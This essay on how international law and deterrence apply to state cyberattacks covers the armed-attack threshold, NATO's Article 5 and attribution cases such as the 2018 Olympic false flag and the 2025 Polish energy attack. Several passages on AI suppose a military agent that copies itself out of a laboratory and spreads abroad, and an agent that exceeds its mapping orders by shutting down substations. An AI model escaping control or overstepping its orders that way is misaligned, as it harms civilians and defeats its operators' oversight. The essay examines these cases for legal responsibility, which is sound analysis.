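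No government has yet had to apply its position to a real case. France observed in 2019 that no state had ever classed a cyberattack against itself as an armed attack, and Brazil said in 2021 that, as far as was generally understood, none had even alleged a breach of the ban on the use of force. The positions therefore set out how governments say they would judge a future attack, and their lawyers wrote them without the pressure of a real one.

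### Three attacks judged by the criteria

Suppose a state's hackers switch off a region's substations on a mild afternoon. Two million people lose power, engineers restore it in two hours, and nobody is hurt. The harm is immediate and direct, the intruders have reached deep into the control network, and a government is behind the attack. But the harm is not severe, and severity counts most. France specifically excludes attacks with limited or reversible effects from the armed-attack category. Norway might call this a use of force, because it says sabotage of the power grid could qualify if the sabotage severely disrupts the functioning of the state. Most governments would probably call it a breach of sovereignty, and also of non-intervention if the attacker was trying to extract a concession.

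The victim may protest, expel diplomats, impose sanctions and take proportionate countermeasures, but it may not use force. Since the blackout is over, the victim would have to aim any countermeasures at obtaining compensation or an assurance that the attacker will not repeat the attack.

Germany holds that a cyber operation within a wider military attack should be judged as part of that attack, so the same two-hour outage could be treated differently during a raid. Caracas had a blackout when American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. According to SecurityWeek, most of the city got its power back within minutes, while some neighbourhoods near the military base waited up to 36 hours. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) notes that physical damage to at least three substations makes it unclear how much of the blackout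 hackers caused. That uncertainty hardly matters for the law on force, because troops were landing at the same time. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* gives a Russian parallel from 2022, when the military hacking unit Sandworm timed power cuts in Ukraine to coincide with missile strikes.

**A week-long winter blackout with deaths.** Suppose the blackout in the winter example lasts seven days and forty people die of cold or in hospitals whose generators fail. A missile that killed forty people would be an armed attack, so severity alone nearly settles the matter. The attacker's best legal argument is that it caused the deaths only indirectly, because the hackers turned off the electricity but people died from the effects of frozen pipes, old boilers and empty fuel tanks. The link between a cyberattack and a death can be hard to prove. ICT4Peace's *Self-Defence against Cyberattacks* (2021) cites a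 German woman whose death in 2020 the press linked to a suspected cyberattack. But Germany counts indirect deaths, and Australia and New Zealand count consequences that the attacker could reasonably expect. Deaths from cold are easy to foresee when someone cuts off the heating of two million people in January.

Most of the governments in the table would therefore have grounds to call this an armed attack. The victim could defend itself by force, and its allies could join in if it asked them, but it would have to report its action to the Security Council. The law would not limit it to a cyberattack in response. Poland argues that if victims could respond only by hacking, a state that depends little on computers would have nothing to fear.

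However, self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, which is a problem for the proposal for agreed penalties. The Dutch government accepts force in self-defence only if it is intended to end the attack, goes no further than that, and has no workable alternative. It also demands convincing proof of who was responsible. If power returns on the seventh day and the allies identify the culprit on the twentieth, bombing the culprit's hacking unit would be retaliation unless they could show that more attacks were on the way. The Nicaragua judgment suggests that a court would look closely at the delay. Going to war over a blackout that has ended may therefore be unlawful, and an attacker who knows this may lower its estimate of c, the chance that the allies will act.

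**Dormant malware in a water utility.** In the last case, an engineer finds hidden software that would let a foreign state shut down a city's water pumps. Nobody has used it. The intrusion is highly invasive and reaches a sensitive target, but it has caused no harm beyond the cost of removing it, so it is very unlikely to be a use of force. France has said that breaking into military systems to weaken French defences could be a use of force, but that example does not cover a civilian water company.

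Article 2(4) also bans threats, and *Cyber-rattling (2024)*, an article in a journal on the law of force, is about whether pre-positioning can be a threat in that sense. The positions states have published make that difficult to argue. Japan presumes that a threat means a state indicating that it will use force unless others accept its demands, and Finland says a threat should be precise and directed against another state. A state that is trying to hide its software communicates nothing. That could change if it let the software's existence be known during a dispute, for example by having a diplomat mention how fragile the city's water supply is.

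The discovery would not usually justify striking first, either. France accepts pre-emptive self-defence only against an attack that is "imminent and certain", and Germany rejects strikes on a prospective attacker who has not yet begun to attack. Australia and most of the Tallinn experts are more permissive and would let a state act when the attacker is clearly committed and the victim is about to lose its last chance to defend itself. But the engineer can delete the software once she has found it, so the victim would still have a chance to defend itself.

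The remaining responses are protest, retorsion and, for governments that regard the intrusion as a breach of sovereignty, countermeasures. The narrow American view of sovereignty weakens Washington's legal case against intrusions like Volt Typhoon's, although it suits a country that carries out similar intrusions abroad. Harding's proposal to treat every cyberattack on critical infrastructure as destructive in purpose would put dormant malware in a much more serious category than most governments do. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, faults the law, which covers the start and conduct of war but neglects the peacetime preparations that shape it.

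### Whether AI needs a category of its own

None of the criteria depends on whether software or staff carried out the attack. Schmitt and Pakkam trace this to a 1996 opinion in which the International Court of Justice held that the Charter covers any use of force "regardless of the weapons employed". The winter blackout falls into the same category whether fifty hackers or one officer with fifty AI agents caused it.

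The last-chance standard was designed for attacks that leave little time to respond, though speed is one feature of AI that might still justify special treatment. In 2017 Australia's attorney-general, George Brandis, asked whether a state must wait for an attack that an enemy could launch "in a split-second", and software that can plan and adapt by itself makes the question more pressing. But a looser rule for AI would allow a government to strike because a rival owned a capable agent, and the African Union's members already doubt whether the Charter permits any self-defence before an attack.

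AI may let a state mount many minor attacks instead of one grave one. The Tallinn Manual experts, France and Singapore would all assess related attacks together if one attacker, or several acting in concert, carried them out. The existing test can therefore cover twenty small blackouts if the victim can prove that they were part of one campaign.

Loss of control is harder to cover with a test based on effects, because the test cannot be applied until harm occurs. A military agent that copied itself out of a laboratory and spread abroad, as Dubber and Lazar fear, might not count as a use of force until it damaged something, and by then its makers might be unable to stop it. Lubin adds that developers settle many legal and moral questions in peacetime, when they design such systems. There is no rule here about building and releasing such agents, and one would have more in common with arms control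 than with self-defence. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. In 2012, as State Department legal adviser, Harold Koh gave the standard American examples of cyber force: a nuclear meltdown, an opened dam and crashing airliners.

A separate penalty category for AI attacks would probably do more harm than good. The allies would have to prove both who attacked them and that AI did a substantial part of the work, which may be impossible if the attacker ran an open-weight model on its own machines. A state could get a lighter penalty for causing the same deaths by having people do more of the work. Because many hackers now use AI for something, the allies would also argue about how much is substantial while the victim waited for help. A pledge could set its threshold by the harm done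 and still treat the release of an uncontrolled agent as a reason for a heavier penalty.

### NATO's Article 5

The closest thing to an agreed response is Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, under which NATO members treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. At their 2014 summit in Wales, they declared that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke it. Codreanu describes the condition for doing so as an impact on society equal to that of a conventional attack.

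NATO went further in June 2021, when its *Brussels Summit Communiqué* (2021) recognised that the cumulative impact of serious cyberattacks "might, in certain circumstances" amount to an armed attack. Defense One (2021) considered the word "cumulative" the most important change, because it allows the alliance to look at a whole campaign. The 2023 Vilnius summit repeated the idea, with the qualification that the North Atlantic Council, where all members sit, would decide case by case.

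Article 5 requires each member to assist the victim with "such action as it deems necessary", which may include armed force but does not have to. One ally could send aircraft and another a team of software engineers, and both would have met the obligation. This makes it easier for 32 governments to agree that an armed attack has happened, since agreeing commits them to little. It also means that an attacker cannot tell from the treaty how large the penalty would be. In the earlier formula, Article 5 may raise c, the chance of some response, but it leaves L, the loss that the response would cause, almost entirely unspecified.

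### Albania in 2022

Albania, a NATO member, came close to testing this. According to CCDCOE's *Homeland Justice operations against Albania (2022)*, intrusions began in autumn 2021, and the main attacks, generally attributed to Iran, followed on 15 July and 9 September 2022. The July attack hit government websites. On 7 September the prime minister, Edi Rama, cut diplomatic relations with Iran and expelled its embassy staff. No country was previously known to have cut relations over a cyberattack, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Albania Cuts Diplomatic Ties with Iran over July Cyberattack* (2022).

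That October, Politico's *Albania weighed invoking NATO's Article 5 over Iranian cyberattack* (2022) reported Rama as saying that his government had also considered invoking Article 5. The government did not invoke it. AFP's *NATO condemns alleged Iranian cyberattack on Albania* (2022) reported that NATO's members condemned the attack, expressed solidarity and promised to help strengthen Albania's defences. The second main attack came the next day.

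International Policy Digest's *Iran Seriously Misjudged Things when it Attacked Albania* praised Rama for his restraint and for avoiding a conflict that could have spread through the Middle East. He also had a weak legal case for invoking NATO's Article 5. The attack disrupted people's daily lives, but its effects were far from those of a bombing, and Rama himself said it had failed because Albania's systems were resilient. Breaking off relations, by contrast, is retorsion, which Albania could do without meeting any threshold or asking permission. If Albania had invoked Article 5 and been refused, other governments would have learned that NATO was willing to let this kind of attack pass.

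### A published line or a vague one

Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, said that both the extent of the attack that would trigger Article 5 and the allies' response "must remain purposefully vague". China has been even vaguer. Ku notes that it has generally avoided discussing how the law on force applies to cyber operations. The alternative is to publish a specific threshold, such as a promise to punish any blackout that lasts more than three days.

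When states publish the threshold for an act of war, an attacker learns what is forbidden and also how far it can go. *Legal Deterrence by Denial* (2025) describes governments that pursue their aims through acts that avoid the law's relatively clear red lines on armed force, and recommends legal responses that deny those governments the gains.

The formula from the first section shows the tradeoff between a published threshold and a vague one. Suppose the chance of correct blame is 60% and the penalty is 100. A week-long blackout is worth 10 to the attacker and a two-day blackout is worth 6. If the government publishes a three-day threshold, the attacker puts the chance of being punished once blamed at 30% above the threshold and 5% below it. The expected penalty is 18 for the long blackout, which the attacker abandons, and 3 for the short one, which it carries out. If the threshold is vague,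 the attacker guesses 15% for both. Each blackout then has an expected penalty of 9, so the attacker abandons the short one and carries out the long one. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. A government that cares most about preventing deaths should prefer the published threshold, while one more worried about constant smaller attacks has more reason to stay vague.

The allies could try to have both by publishing a line for the worst attacks and refusing to rule out punishment for smaller ones. If the attacker then expected a 30% chance of punishment for an attack above the line and a 15% chance for one below it, neither blackout would be worth carrying out. But an attacker may treat silence about smaller attacks as permission, especially after the allies have let a few go unpunished.

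The armed-attack threshold restricts only the use of force, so the allies can set any threshold they like for ordinary sanctions. They could announce that any state that deliberately causes a blackout, even one of two hours, will lose access to their banks, and leave open how serious an attack would have to be before they considered military action. They could lawfully impose the announced penalty even after power is restored.

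## How an attack is traced to a state

Before the twelve allies in the winter example can punish anyone, they have to find out who caused the blackout, a process specialists call attribution. Investigators have to determine which machines and tools the attackers used, which people operated them, and which state, if any, is responsible for those people. Each question needs different evidence, and investigators can get one answer right and the next one wrong.

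### Machines, people and states

To identify the machines and tools used in an attack, investigators examine what the intruders left in the victim's network, mainly login records, malicious files and the addresses of outside computers that connected to it. They compare the files with known malware and ask hosting and telecom companies about the addresses. This can take days, or months if the records are gone. Attackers can spoil the evidence by erasing logs, using tools that anyone can download, copying another group's code, or working through hijacked computers. After a 2025 attack on a Polish energy company, the Slovak security company ESET traced one connection to the server of a children's programming school in Vladivostok. ESET concluded that someone had probably broken into the server, so the Russian address was weak evidence of where the attackers were from.

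When several intrusions share tools, addresses and methods, investigators treat them as the work of one group and give it a name. Each security company picks its own names, so one Russian group has at least seven.

Identifying the people behind an attack takes longer. US prosecutors charged six Russians in October 2020 over attacks by the hacking group Sandworm, which had cut off power in Ukraine as early as December 2015. Investigators look for habits such as regular working hours, repeated spelling mistakes, or a password that someone also used elsewhere. Attackers who know this can keep another country's office hours or leave comments in another language. An intelligence service may also break into the attackers' computers or recruit one of them as an informant, who is much harder to fool.

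Connecting those people to a state requires evidence about whom they work for, such as a military rank, an order or a salary. A government can hide the connection by hiring a company, using a criminal gang, or inventing a group of patriotic volunteers who claim responsibility. How long it takes to trace an attack depends partly on politics, because ministers decide when to reveal what their intelligence services have told them.

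### The forged clue at the 2018 Winter Olympics

In February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware wiped computers belonging to the organisers. The stadium's wireless network failed and some spectators could not print their tickets. North Korea was an obvious suspect, and the code seemed to support that suspicion. Programs built with Microsoft's tools contain a hidden block of data, the "Rich header", that records which versions of the tools were used. The header in this malware matched one in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Other researchers found similarities to Chinese malware.

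The Russian security company Kaspersky then noticed that the header described an older version of Microsoft's tools than the one used to build the malware. Somebody had copied the header from a North Korean program as a false flag, a clue meant to incriminate someone else.

The discovery removed the best evidence against North Korea but did not identify the real culprit. Within weeks, American officials were privately telling reporters that Russian military intelligence was responsible. The public charges against the six Russians, which also covered this attack, came 32 months after the opening ceremony. Allies who had promised to respond within a week might have punished North Korea. Investigators caught this forgery because the forger made a mistake. Successful forgeries go undetected, so nobody knows how common they are.

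### When a state is responsible

Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs counts as the conduct of the state. An army hacking unit is an organ, so once investigators have traced a blackout to it, they do not have to prove that a minister ordered the attack.

Under Article 8, the conduct of people outside the government counts as the state's if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In *Cyber / Russia*, a July 2026 statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the EU used almost the same words to describe some of the criminals, self-proclaimed activists and companies linked to Russia.

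A state's control over a group is hard to prove. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice asked whether the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras were said to have broken the laws of war. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that it was not enough to finance, organise and equip a group, select its targets and plan its operation as a whole. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a looser test of "overall control" in the Tadić case in 1999, but the International Law Commission kept the stricter one.

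If an intelligence service pays a criminal gang and gives it stolen passwords and a list of power companies, but the gang decides for itself when and how to cause a blackout, the service's government may not be legally responsible for the blackout. It would still be responsible for its own acts, such as handing over the passwords. Other governments could also accuse it of failing to stop attacks from its territory, although states disagree about how far that duty applies to computer networks. A government that wants to avoid blame therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to work through a gang and keep its instructions loose.

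International law has no settled standard of proof for attributing an attack to a state. In 1949, when Britain blamed Albania for mines off the Albanian coast, the International Court of Justice accepted circumstantial evidence only if it left no room for reasonable doubt. In 2003 it declined to hold Iran responsible for a mine that had damaged an American warship, finding the evidence suggestive but inconclusive. Few cyberattacks are likely to come before a court, however. In his 2016 speech, Brian Egan said that a state judges the facts for itself and has to act reasonably, but does not need absolute certainty. Britain said in 2018 that a state has no legal duty to publish its evidence. But if the allies took countermeasures against the wrong state, they would themselves be breaking the law.

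### The attack on Poland's energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers tried to destroy equipment at dozens of Polish energy sites. Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, published the main account, *Energy Sector Incident Report*, a month later.

The attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a heat and power plant with nearly half a million customers, and a manufacturing company that they seem to have picked opportunistically. At the farms, they targeted the controllers that grid operators use to monitor and command each site. Most of the farms used Hitachi controllers that still had their factory logins. The attackers logged in and installed corrupted software that made the devices restart endlessly. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, which kept producing electricity. CERT Polska reported that the grid would have stayed stable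 even if all 30 had stopped.

On 29 December 2025, attackers released DynoWiper, malware that destroys files, at the large heat and power plant. Security software stopped it on more than 100 machines where it had already started. CERT Polska found signs of intruders at the plant going back to March 2025, but could not fully confirm that they were the same people.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes a second, smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Its steam turbine stopped that morning, but the operators restarted the system quickly and no customer lost heat. The company assumed that a maintenance contractor had made a mistake. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew about the others, and then needed more than three months to work out what had happened.

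The intruders entered through a wind farm and crossed into the plant over a private mobile network the grid operator used to communicate with both sites. CERT Polska knew of no earlier attack by that route. Before leaving, the intruders damaged the plant controller they had used as a gateway and reset the wind farm's router and firewall. The plant's staff unintentionally erased more evidence when they reset the turbine's controllers to get it running again. The router's old software happened to keep a record of logins that survived a factory reset, which helped investigators.

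CERT Polska based its attribution of the main attack on the hijacked servers and Cisco routers the attackers had worked through. Traffic from these machines largely matched what Cisco and the FBI had described for a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. The Hacker News (2026) reported that analysts link this group to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. The group had long been interested in energy companies, but nobody had publicly described it destroying anything before.

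ESET, whose software had blocked the wiper, compared the tools and blamed Sandworm instead, with medium confidence. Researchers generally place Sandworm in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. DynoWiper skipped certain folders and treated small and large files differently, much like a wiper that Sandworm had used on a Ukrainian financial institution the month before. The attackers had also spread it through the same Windows administration feature, and ESET knew of no other group that had recently used wipers in the EU. As evidence against its conclusion, ESET noted that Sandworm had usually confined itself to spying in Poland or disguised its destruction as a ransom attack. The American industrial security company Dragos worked on one of the incidents. Its report, *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, attributes the attack with moderate confidence to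 a group Dragos calls ELECTRUM, which overlaps with Sandworm.

CERT Polska had considered the resemblance to Sandworm's tools but found it too general to support an attribution, and it could not determine whether Sandworm had taken part. ESET suggested that both answers could be right, since one group may have broken in and handed the network to another. ESET had confirmed that a group called UAC-0099 did this for Sandworm in Ukraine in 2025. But it had not seen how the attackers first got into the Polish company, so it could not check whether the same thing had happened there.

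The disagreement over whether the FSB or the GRU carried out the attack makes little legal difference, because both are organs of the Russian state and Russia is responsible either way. It matters more if the allies want to punish particular officers, and it gives Moscow something to cite when it denies involvement.

### What Poland and its allies did

Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, blamed groups directly linked to the Russian services on 15 January, 17 days after the attack, according to the Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026). RBC-Ukraine quoted him as saying that there was "no hard evidence", although he had little doubt about who had inspired the attack. CERT Polska published its findings two weeks after his accusation.

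On 13 July, 28 weeks after the attack, Britain announced in *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* that it and EU member states blamed Centre 16. Holyrood, a Scottish magazine, reported that Britain considers Centre 16 and Static Tundra to be the same group, which matches CERT Polska's finding. Neither Britain nor the EU gave evidence in its announcement. Britain said the attack could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people, whereas Tusk had spoken of half a million people losing heating, and CERT Polska's similar figure also counts heat customers. Allies who base a penalty on the harm an attack could have done would need to settle such differences first.

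The EU froze the assets of nine people and four organisations and banned the people from travelling. Britain imposed sanctions on 24 people and organisations. Koroleva (2026) noted in *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* that the EU did not include Centre 16 itself. The EU's targets included GRU officers, criminals and a pro-Russian hacking group that had attacked Western water and energy companies. Britain's list was similar, and its announcement did not identify anyone on it as a member of Centre 16. So the EU and Britain mainly sanctioned people they blamed for other operations. Germany summoned Russia's ambassador and France planned to do the same (WSLS, 2026). The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) welcomed the sanctions and said that Russia's actions had violated international law.

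### What AI hides and what it records

According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025), intelligence agencies have identified many attackers largely through human signals, such as their way of designing exploits or their reuse of old malware. An AI system that writes new tools for every attack leaves fewer of these signals.

In the Polish attack, for example, the attackers used a different wiper at the manufacturing company. CERT Polska named it LazyWiper and believes a language model wrote most of it. One part contained nonsensical comments and destroyed files by a method slower than overwriting them. CERT Polska could tell that a model had probably written the code, but not who had asked for it, so it did not use the script for attribution. DynoWiper, by contrast, contained a folder name with a missing space. CERT Polska included that error in its rule for detecting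 the malware, so the error could also help link a later attack to this one.

AI removes other clues as well. In the spring of 2025, the intruders at the large plant worked mostly during business hours, whereas an agent can work any hours its operator chooses. AI may also make false flags easier. The forger at the Olympics overlooked a mismatch between the header and the rest of the program, and a capable model could check for such mismatches before the attack.

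Attackers still need computers to work from. CERT Polska based its attribution on hijacked servers and routers, and that evidence did not depend on how the code was written. Investigators may therefore come to rely more on network records, which would make it a bigger problem when attackers erase them or victims never kept them.

An attacker who uses an AI model on a company's servers also leaves a new kind of evidence. The company can see the requests, when they arrived, which account sent them, and often the names of the targets. Investigators normally have to guess an intruder's purpose from the intruder's actions, but these logs might contain an instruction to find out which breaker feeds a hospital. That would help investigators distinguish preparation for sabotage from ordinary spying.

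AI companies' logs have weaknesses as evidence against a state. A customer can open an account under a false name, buy access through a reseller or write in a foreign language to mislead the company. The company also decides what to publish, and Anthropic published no evidence for its 2025 accusation against a Chinese state group. Most of the leading closed models belong to American companies, so a government accused by Washington could dismiss the logs as partisan. The allies could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand how companies should preserve logs after a major attack and which allied investigators may inspect them.

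AI companies' logs do not help if the attacker runs an open-weight model instead. If the attacker rents computers to run it, the hosting company may still have billing records. A state with its own data centre leaves no such records, so investigators have only the traces in the victim's network unless they seize the state's computers or a spy copies its files. Company logs are therefore likely to help identify mainly careless states and those that need the strongest models.

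### An agent that exceeds its orders

If a military unit tells an AI agent to map a foreign power company's control network and the agent shuts down the substations instead, the state is likely to be responsible even though nobody ordered a blackout. Nayak and colleagues argue that Article 4 does not depend on whether a person or a machine carried out the act. Article 7 of the same rules makes a state responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, so a government could hardly expect to avoid responsibility because its software disobeyed.

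Private contractors make it harder to trace an attack to a state. If a state hires a company to map the network and the company's AI agent causes a blackout, the state can argue that it never told anyone to cause one. The victim would then have to prove that the state had effective control of the operation. It is harder still to hold a state responsible when an agent escapes from a laboratory, copies itself across several countries and shuts down a water system a year later. The laboratory may belong to the state, but lawyers disagree about whether a state can use force by accident. The victim might do better to accuse the state of failing to contain a known danger.

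Nayak and colleagues have drafted a treaty clause that would make a state that authorised an autonomous cyber system responsible for harm the system caused within the limits of its authorisation, even if no person chose the target. The state could escape responsibility only by proving that it had kept enough control over the system and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits.

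One test proposed by researchers scores a state's control over an AI system from 0 to 1, based on how well the state can understand, predict and override the system, how much time it has to step in, and how well it can check the system's decisions afterwards. The ability to override counts for 30% of the score. The score a state needs to use the defence rises with the likelihood that the target is civilian, reaching 0.98 for wholly civilian targets such as hospitals or power grids. A hypothetical well-run system scored 0.91, so on these numbers no state could use the defence after an attack on a power grid. The researchers chose the weights and scores as illustrations, and no court has adopted them.

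The draft also has a gap, because its main rule covers only harm within the limits of the authorisation. A state whose agent had exceeded those limits could argue that the rule did not apply, and so it would never need the defence. Article 7 is stricter, because exceeding orders is no excuse. An agreement on penalties could declare that Article 7 applies to AI agents, without inventing a new test.

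### Public accusations

Governments increasingly name attackers together. A joint accusation spreads the risk of retaliation and lets several intelligence services compare evidence. Such accusations commit the governments involved to different degrees. In NATO's *Statement of solidarity by the North Atlantic Council* (2025), the allies recognised that the Czech government had blamed a Chinese group, APT31, for hacking its foreign ministry. This let NATO support the Czechs without adopting their finding. The July 2026 accusation over Poland went further, because Britain and the EU's member states made it themselves. France also accused Centre 16's Unit 61240 of spying on French ministries, in the French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026). Allies that had promised to impose a penalty would each need to adopt the finding,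 since each would be acting on it.

China denies Western accusations and makes its own. In 2022 Chinese investigators accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of hacking a university in Xi'an. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three alleged NSA agents and accused them of attacking the Asian Winter Games and critical infrastructure in the surrounding province. That October, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps the country's official time. Chinese agencies have also claimed that the United States invented the Volt Typhoon story, citing leaked CIA software that could insert foreign-language text into malware to mislead investigators.

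The leaked software shows that the United States had a tool for planting false clues, but it is not evidence that anyone used it in the Volt Typhoon case. The American agencies and their partners had published technical details of that group's activity, which outside companies could compare with their own data. A government in Africa or Latin America may still find it hard to decide which of two great powers to believe when each accuses the other and keeps part of the evidence secret. Agreed penalties would work better if such countries joined in, or at least did not help the attacker avoid them.

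*Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022) contains three chapters by a team from the Carnegie Endowment and three by a team from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a Chinese think tank. Chen Dongxiao, president of the Shanghai institutes, wrote that disagreement over public attribution was increasingly harming U.S.-China relations. One of the Chinese chapters, by the law professor Fan Yang, is about public accusations made without enough evidence.

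Scott Collard, a US Navy officer, proposed using a 1972 maritime agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union as a model for handling cyber incidents. In the 1960s, the two countries' ships and aircraft regularly harassed each other, sometimes with fatal results. The agreement prohibited dangerous manoeuvres, required advance notice of risky activities, and set up private channels for complaints and a yearly review. Officials could then raise an incident without having to answer for it in the press. Collard thinks similar channels would help in cyberspace, where American accusations have been inconsistent in their timing, language and follow-up.

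The comparison with naval encounters has limits. A captain could usually see which navy's ship had cut across his bow, and both governments had an interest in stopping reckless crews. Hidden access to another country's power grid is often deliberate policy, so a private complaint gives the government responsible little reason to give it up. Private channels may be more useful for runaway AI agents, because a government that has lost control of one could warn others and help them recognise it before they mistake it for an attack.

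### An independent attribution body

*Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, proposed an international consortium of technical and policy experts, with no governments as members, that would investigate major attacks and publish its findings. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons provides an intergovernmental precedent. Since 2018, it has had a team that identifies who used chemical weapons in Syria.

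The Polish case shows why a permanent body is attractive. Within about a month, a public agency and two private companies had published detailed findings, and other experts could see where they disagreed. A permanent body could have compared their evidence and asked each for the missing parts. Neutral governments might also trust its conclusion more than an accusation from London or Brussels.

The most serious objection to using an outside body is that it might not get the evidence it needs. It could study malware and network records, but the best proof of who gave an order often comes from intercepted messages or informants, which intelligence services rarely share. The experts in the Polish case could not agree whether the FSB or the GRU was responsible, and an outside body might have had the same difficulty. If its investigation took three months, as the one at the smaller Polish plant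 did, self-defence might also no longer be lawful when it ended.

The accused state may still reject the result. Russia opposed giving the chemical weapons organisation the power to assign blame, and has disputed its findings. Governments would also argue about who belongs to the investigating body. One made up mainly of Western security companies would look biased to China, while Chinese and Russian members might block a finding against their own governments. An inconclusive report could protect an attacker, because allies with strong secret evidence would find it harder to act after independent experts had said they could not tell who was responsible.

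A body with a narrower task would avoid some of these problems. It could collect and preserve the technical evidence soon after an attack, publish what outsiders could check, and say which group's methods the evidence matched. Governments would then decide whether a state was responsible, drawing on their own secret intelligence. The allies would still have to trust one another's intelligence, but not for the technical part of the case.

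## What uncertain blame does to a threat

The formula in the first section treats a state that holds back as safe. In practice, investigators can follow a forged clue, as some did after the 2018 Olympics, and the allies may then punish a state that did nothing. Let f be the chance that they blame a state although it held back. That state still expects to lose f × c × L, where c is the chance that the allies carry out the penalty and L is the loss it causes. Attacking raises the expected loss to p × c × L, where p is the chance of correct blame. Only the difference counts against the attack, so the state attacks when

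G > (p − f) × c × L

With the earlier numbers, p = 0.6, c = 0.3 and L = 100, and with f = 0.2, the state expects to lose 18 if it attacks and 6 if it does not, so attacking adds only 12 to its expected loss. A gain of 10 is still not enough to make attacking worthwhile, but the margin has shrunk from 8 to 2. Once f passes about 0.27, the state attacks. If the allies are equally likely to blame the state whether or not it attacks, p equals f and no penalty, however large, deters it.

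So the allies do not need certainty, but they do need evidence that would look different if the accused state were innocent. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI might make confident attribution impossible. The more specific danger is that AI could narrow the gap between p and f. If rival states use the same AI agents, their attacks may look alike, and evidence about the attacker's methods would then fit the guilty state and its innocent rivals equally well.

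### The blame game

A victim may also know who attacked it and prefer to keep quiet. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models that choice as a game between one attacker and one victim. The attacker gains G if it attacks. The victim then decides whether to blame the attacker, which can mean anything from a public accusation to a counterattack.

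The attacker is either vulnerable or not. Blame costs a vulnerable attacker l and brings the victim a gain g, such as a stronger reputation. Blame does nothing to an invulnerable attacker and costs the victim C, because the victim looks powerless or provokes retaliation. Staying silent costs the victim n, for instance in public anger. (These letters belong to the game, and C has nothing to do with the c in the formula above.) A "knowledgeable" victim can tell which kind of attacker it faces. Any other victim has to guess, and puts the chance that the attacker is vulnerable at v. On average, blame then brings it v × g − (1 − v) × C, while silence brings −n. Blame is the better choice when v is above

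v* = (C − n) / (g + C)

With C = 8, n = 2 and g = 4, the threshold is 6/12, so the victim speaks up if it thinks the attacker is more likely than not to be vulnerable. If people die in the blackout and public anger raises n to 5, the threshold falls to 3/12.

A vulnerable attacker whose victim is below that threshold risks blame only if the victim is knowledgeable, since a knowledgeable victim always blames a vulnerable attacker. If the attacker thinks the chance that the victim is knowledgeable is k, it expects to lose k × l, and it holds back when k is greater than G/l. With a gain of 10 and a loss from blame of 40, it holds back if that chance is above 25%. If blame would lose it only 12, the chance has to be above 83%.

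In the model by Edwards and colleagues, an invulnerable attacker always attacks, however good the victim's investigators are. They therefore conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own attribution, and that it does better to reduce what the attacker gains or increase what it loses. Staying silent can also make sense, because a victim hurts itself by making an accusation it cannot back up. The model uses this to explain why Syria did not immediately acknowledge that Israel had destroyed a nuclear facility Syria was building, let alone blame Israel.

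The result about invulnerable attackers follows almost directly from the definitions, because such an attacker can gain from an attack and cannot lose by it. Many governments that could safely black out a neighbour don't want to. The game also fixes vulnerability before play starts, whereas the allies are trying to create it with their pledge. Their promise to act together makes a state more vulnerable if it keeps its money in the twelve allies' banks, but a state with no money there stays close to invulnerable, at least to that penalty.

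### Several suspects

The blame game has only one possible attacker, but *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) allows any number. In its model, at most one state at a time gets a chance to attack. The victim cannot see what that state did, so it estimates how likely each state is to be guilty from evidence such as the location of servers or the style of the code. It gains by punishing the culprit and loses by punishing anyone else, so it punishes a state only when it is confident enough of that state's guilt. Each state attacks if its gain exceeds the extra punishment it expects from attacking. This is the (p − f) condition again, summed over every kind of evidence the victim might find.

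The model separates three errors that the word "attribution" tends to lump together:

- **False alarm.** The victim sees an attack where there was none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be after its voter database, but the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to run a test.
- **Detection failure.** The victim misses a real attack. Iran blamed faulty parts, incompetence and domestic sabotage while the Stuxnet worm damaged its nuclear centrifuges for more than a year. The Polish heating company that put its turbine failure down to a contractor made the same error.
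- **Misidentification.** The victim blames the wrong attacker. In 1998 the United States attributed intrusions into its military networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where they seemed to originate. Three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel were responsible.

The main finding is that one aggressive state makes the others more willing to attack. Suppose that only two states, a large one and a small one, could have caused the winter blackout, and that the allies punish a state only if they are more than 75% sure it is guilty. Their evidence is four times as likely to appear if the small state did it as if the large one did. If both states attack equally often, the odds are 4 to 1 that the small state did it, so the allies are 80% sure and punish it. If the large state starts attacking three times as often, the same evidence gives odds of only 4 to 3, or 57%, and the allies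 do not punish the small state even if it is guilty.

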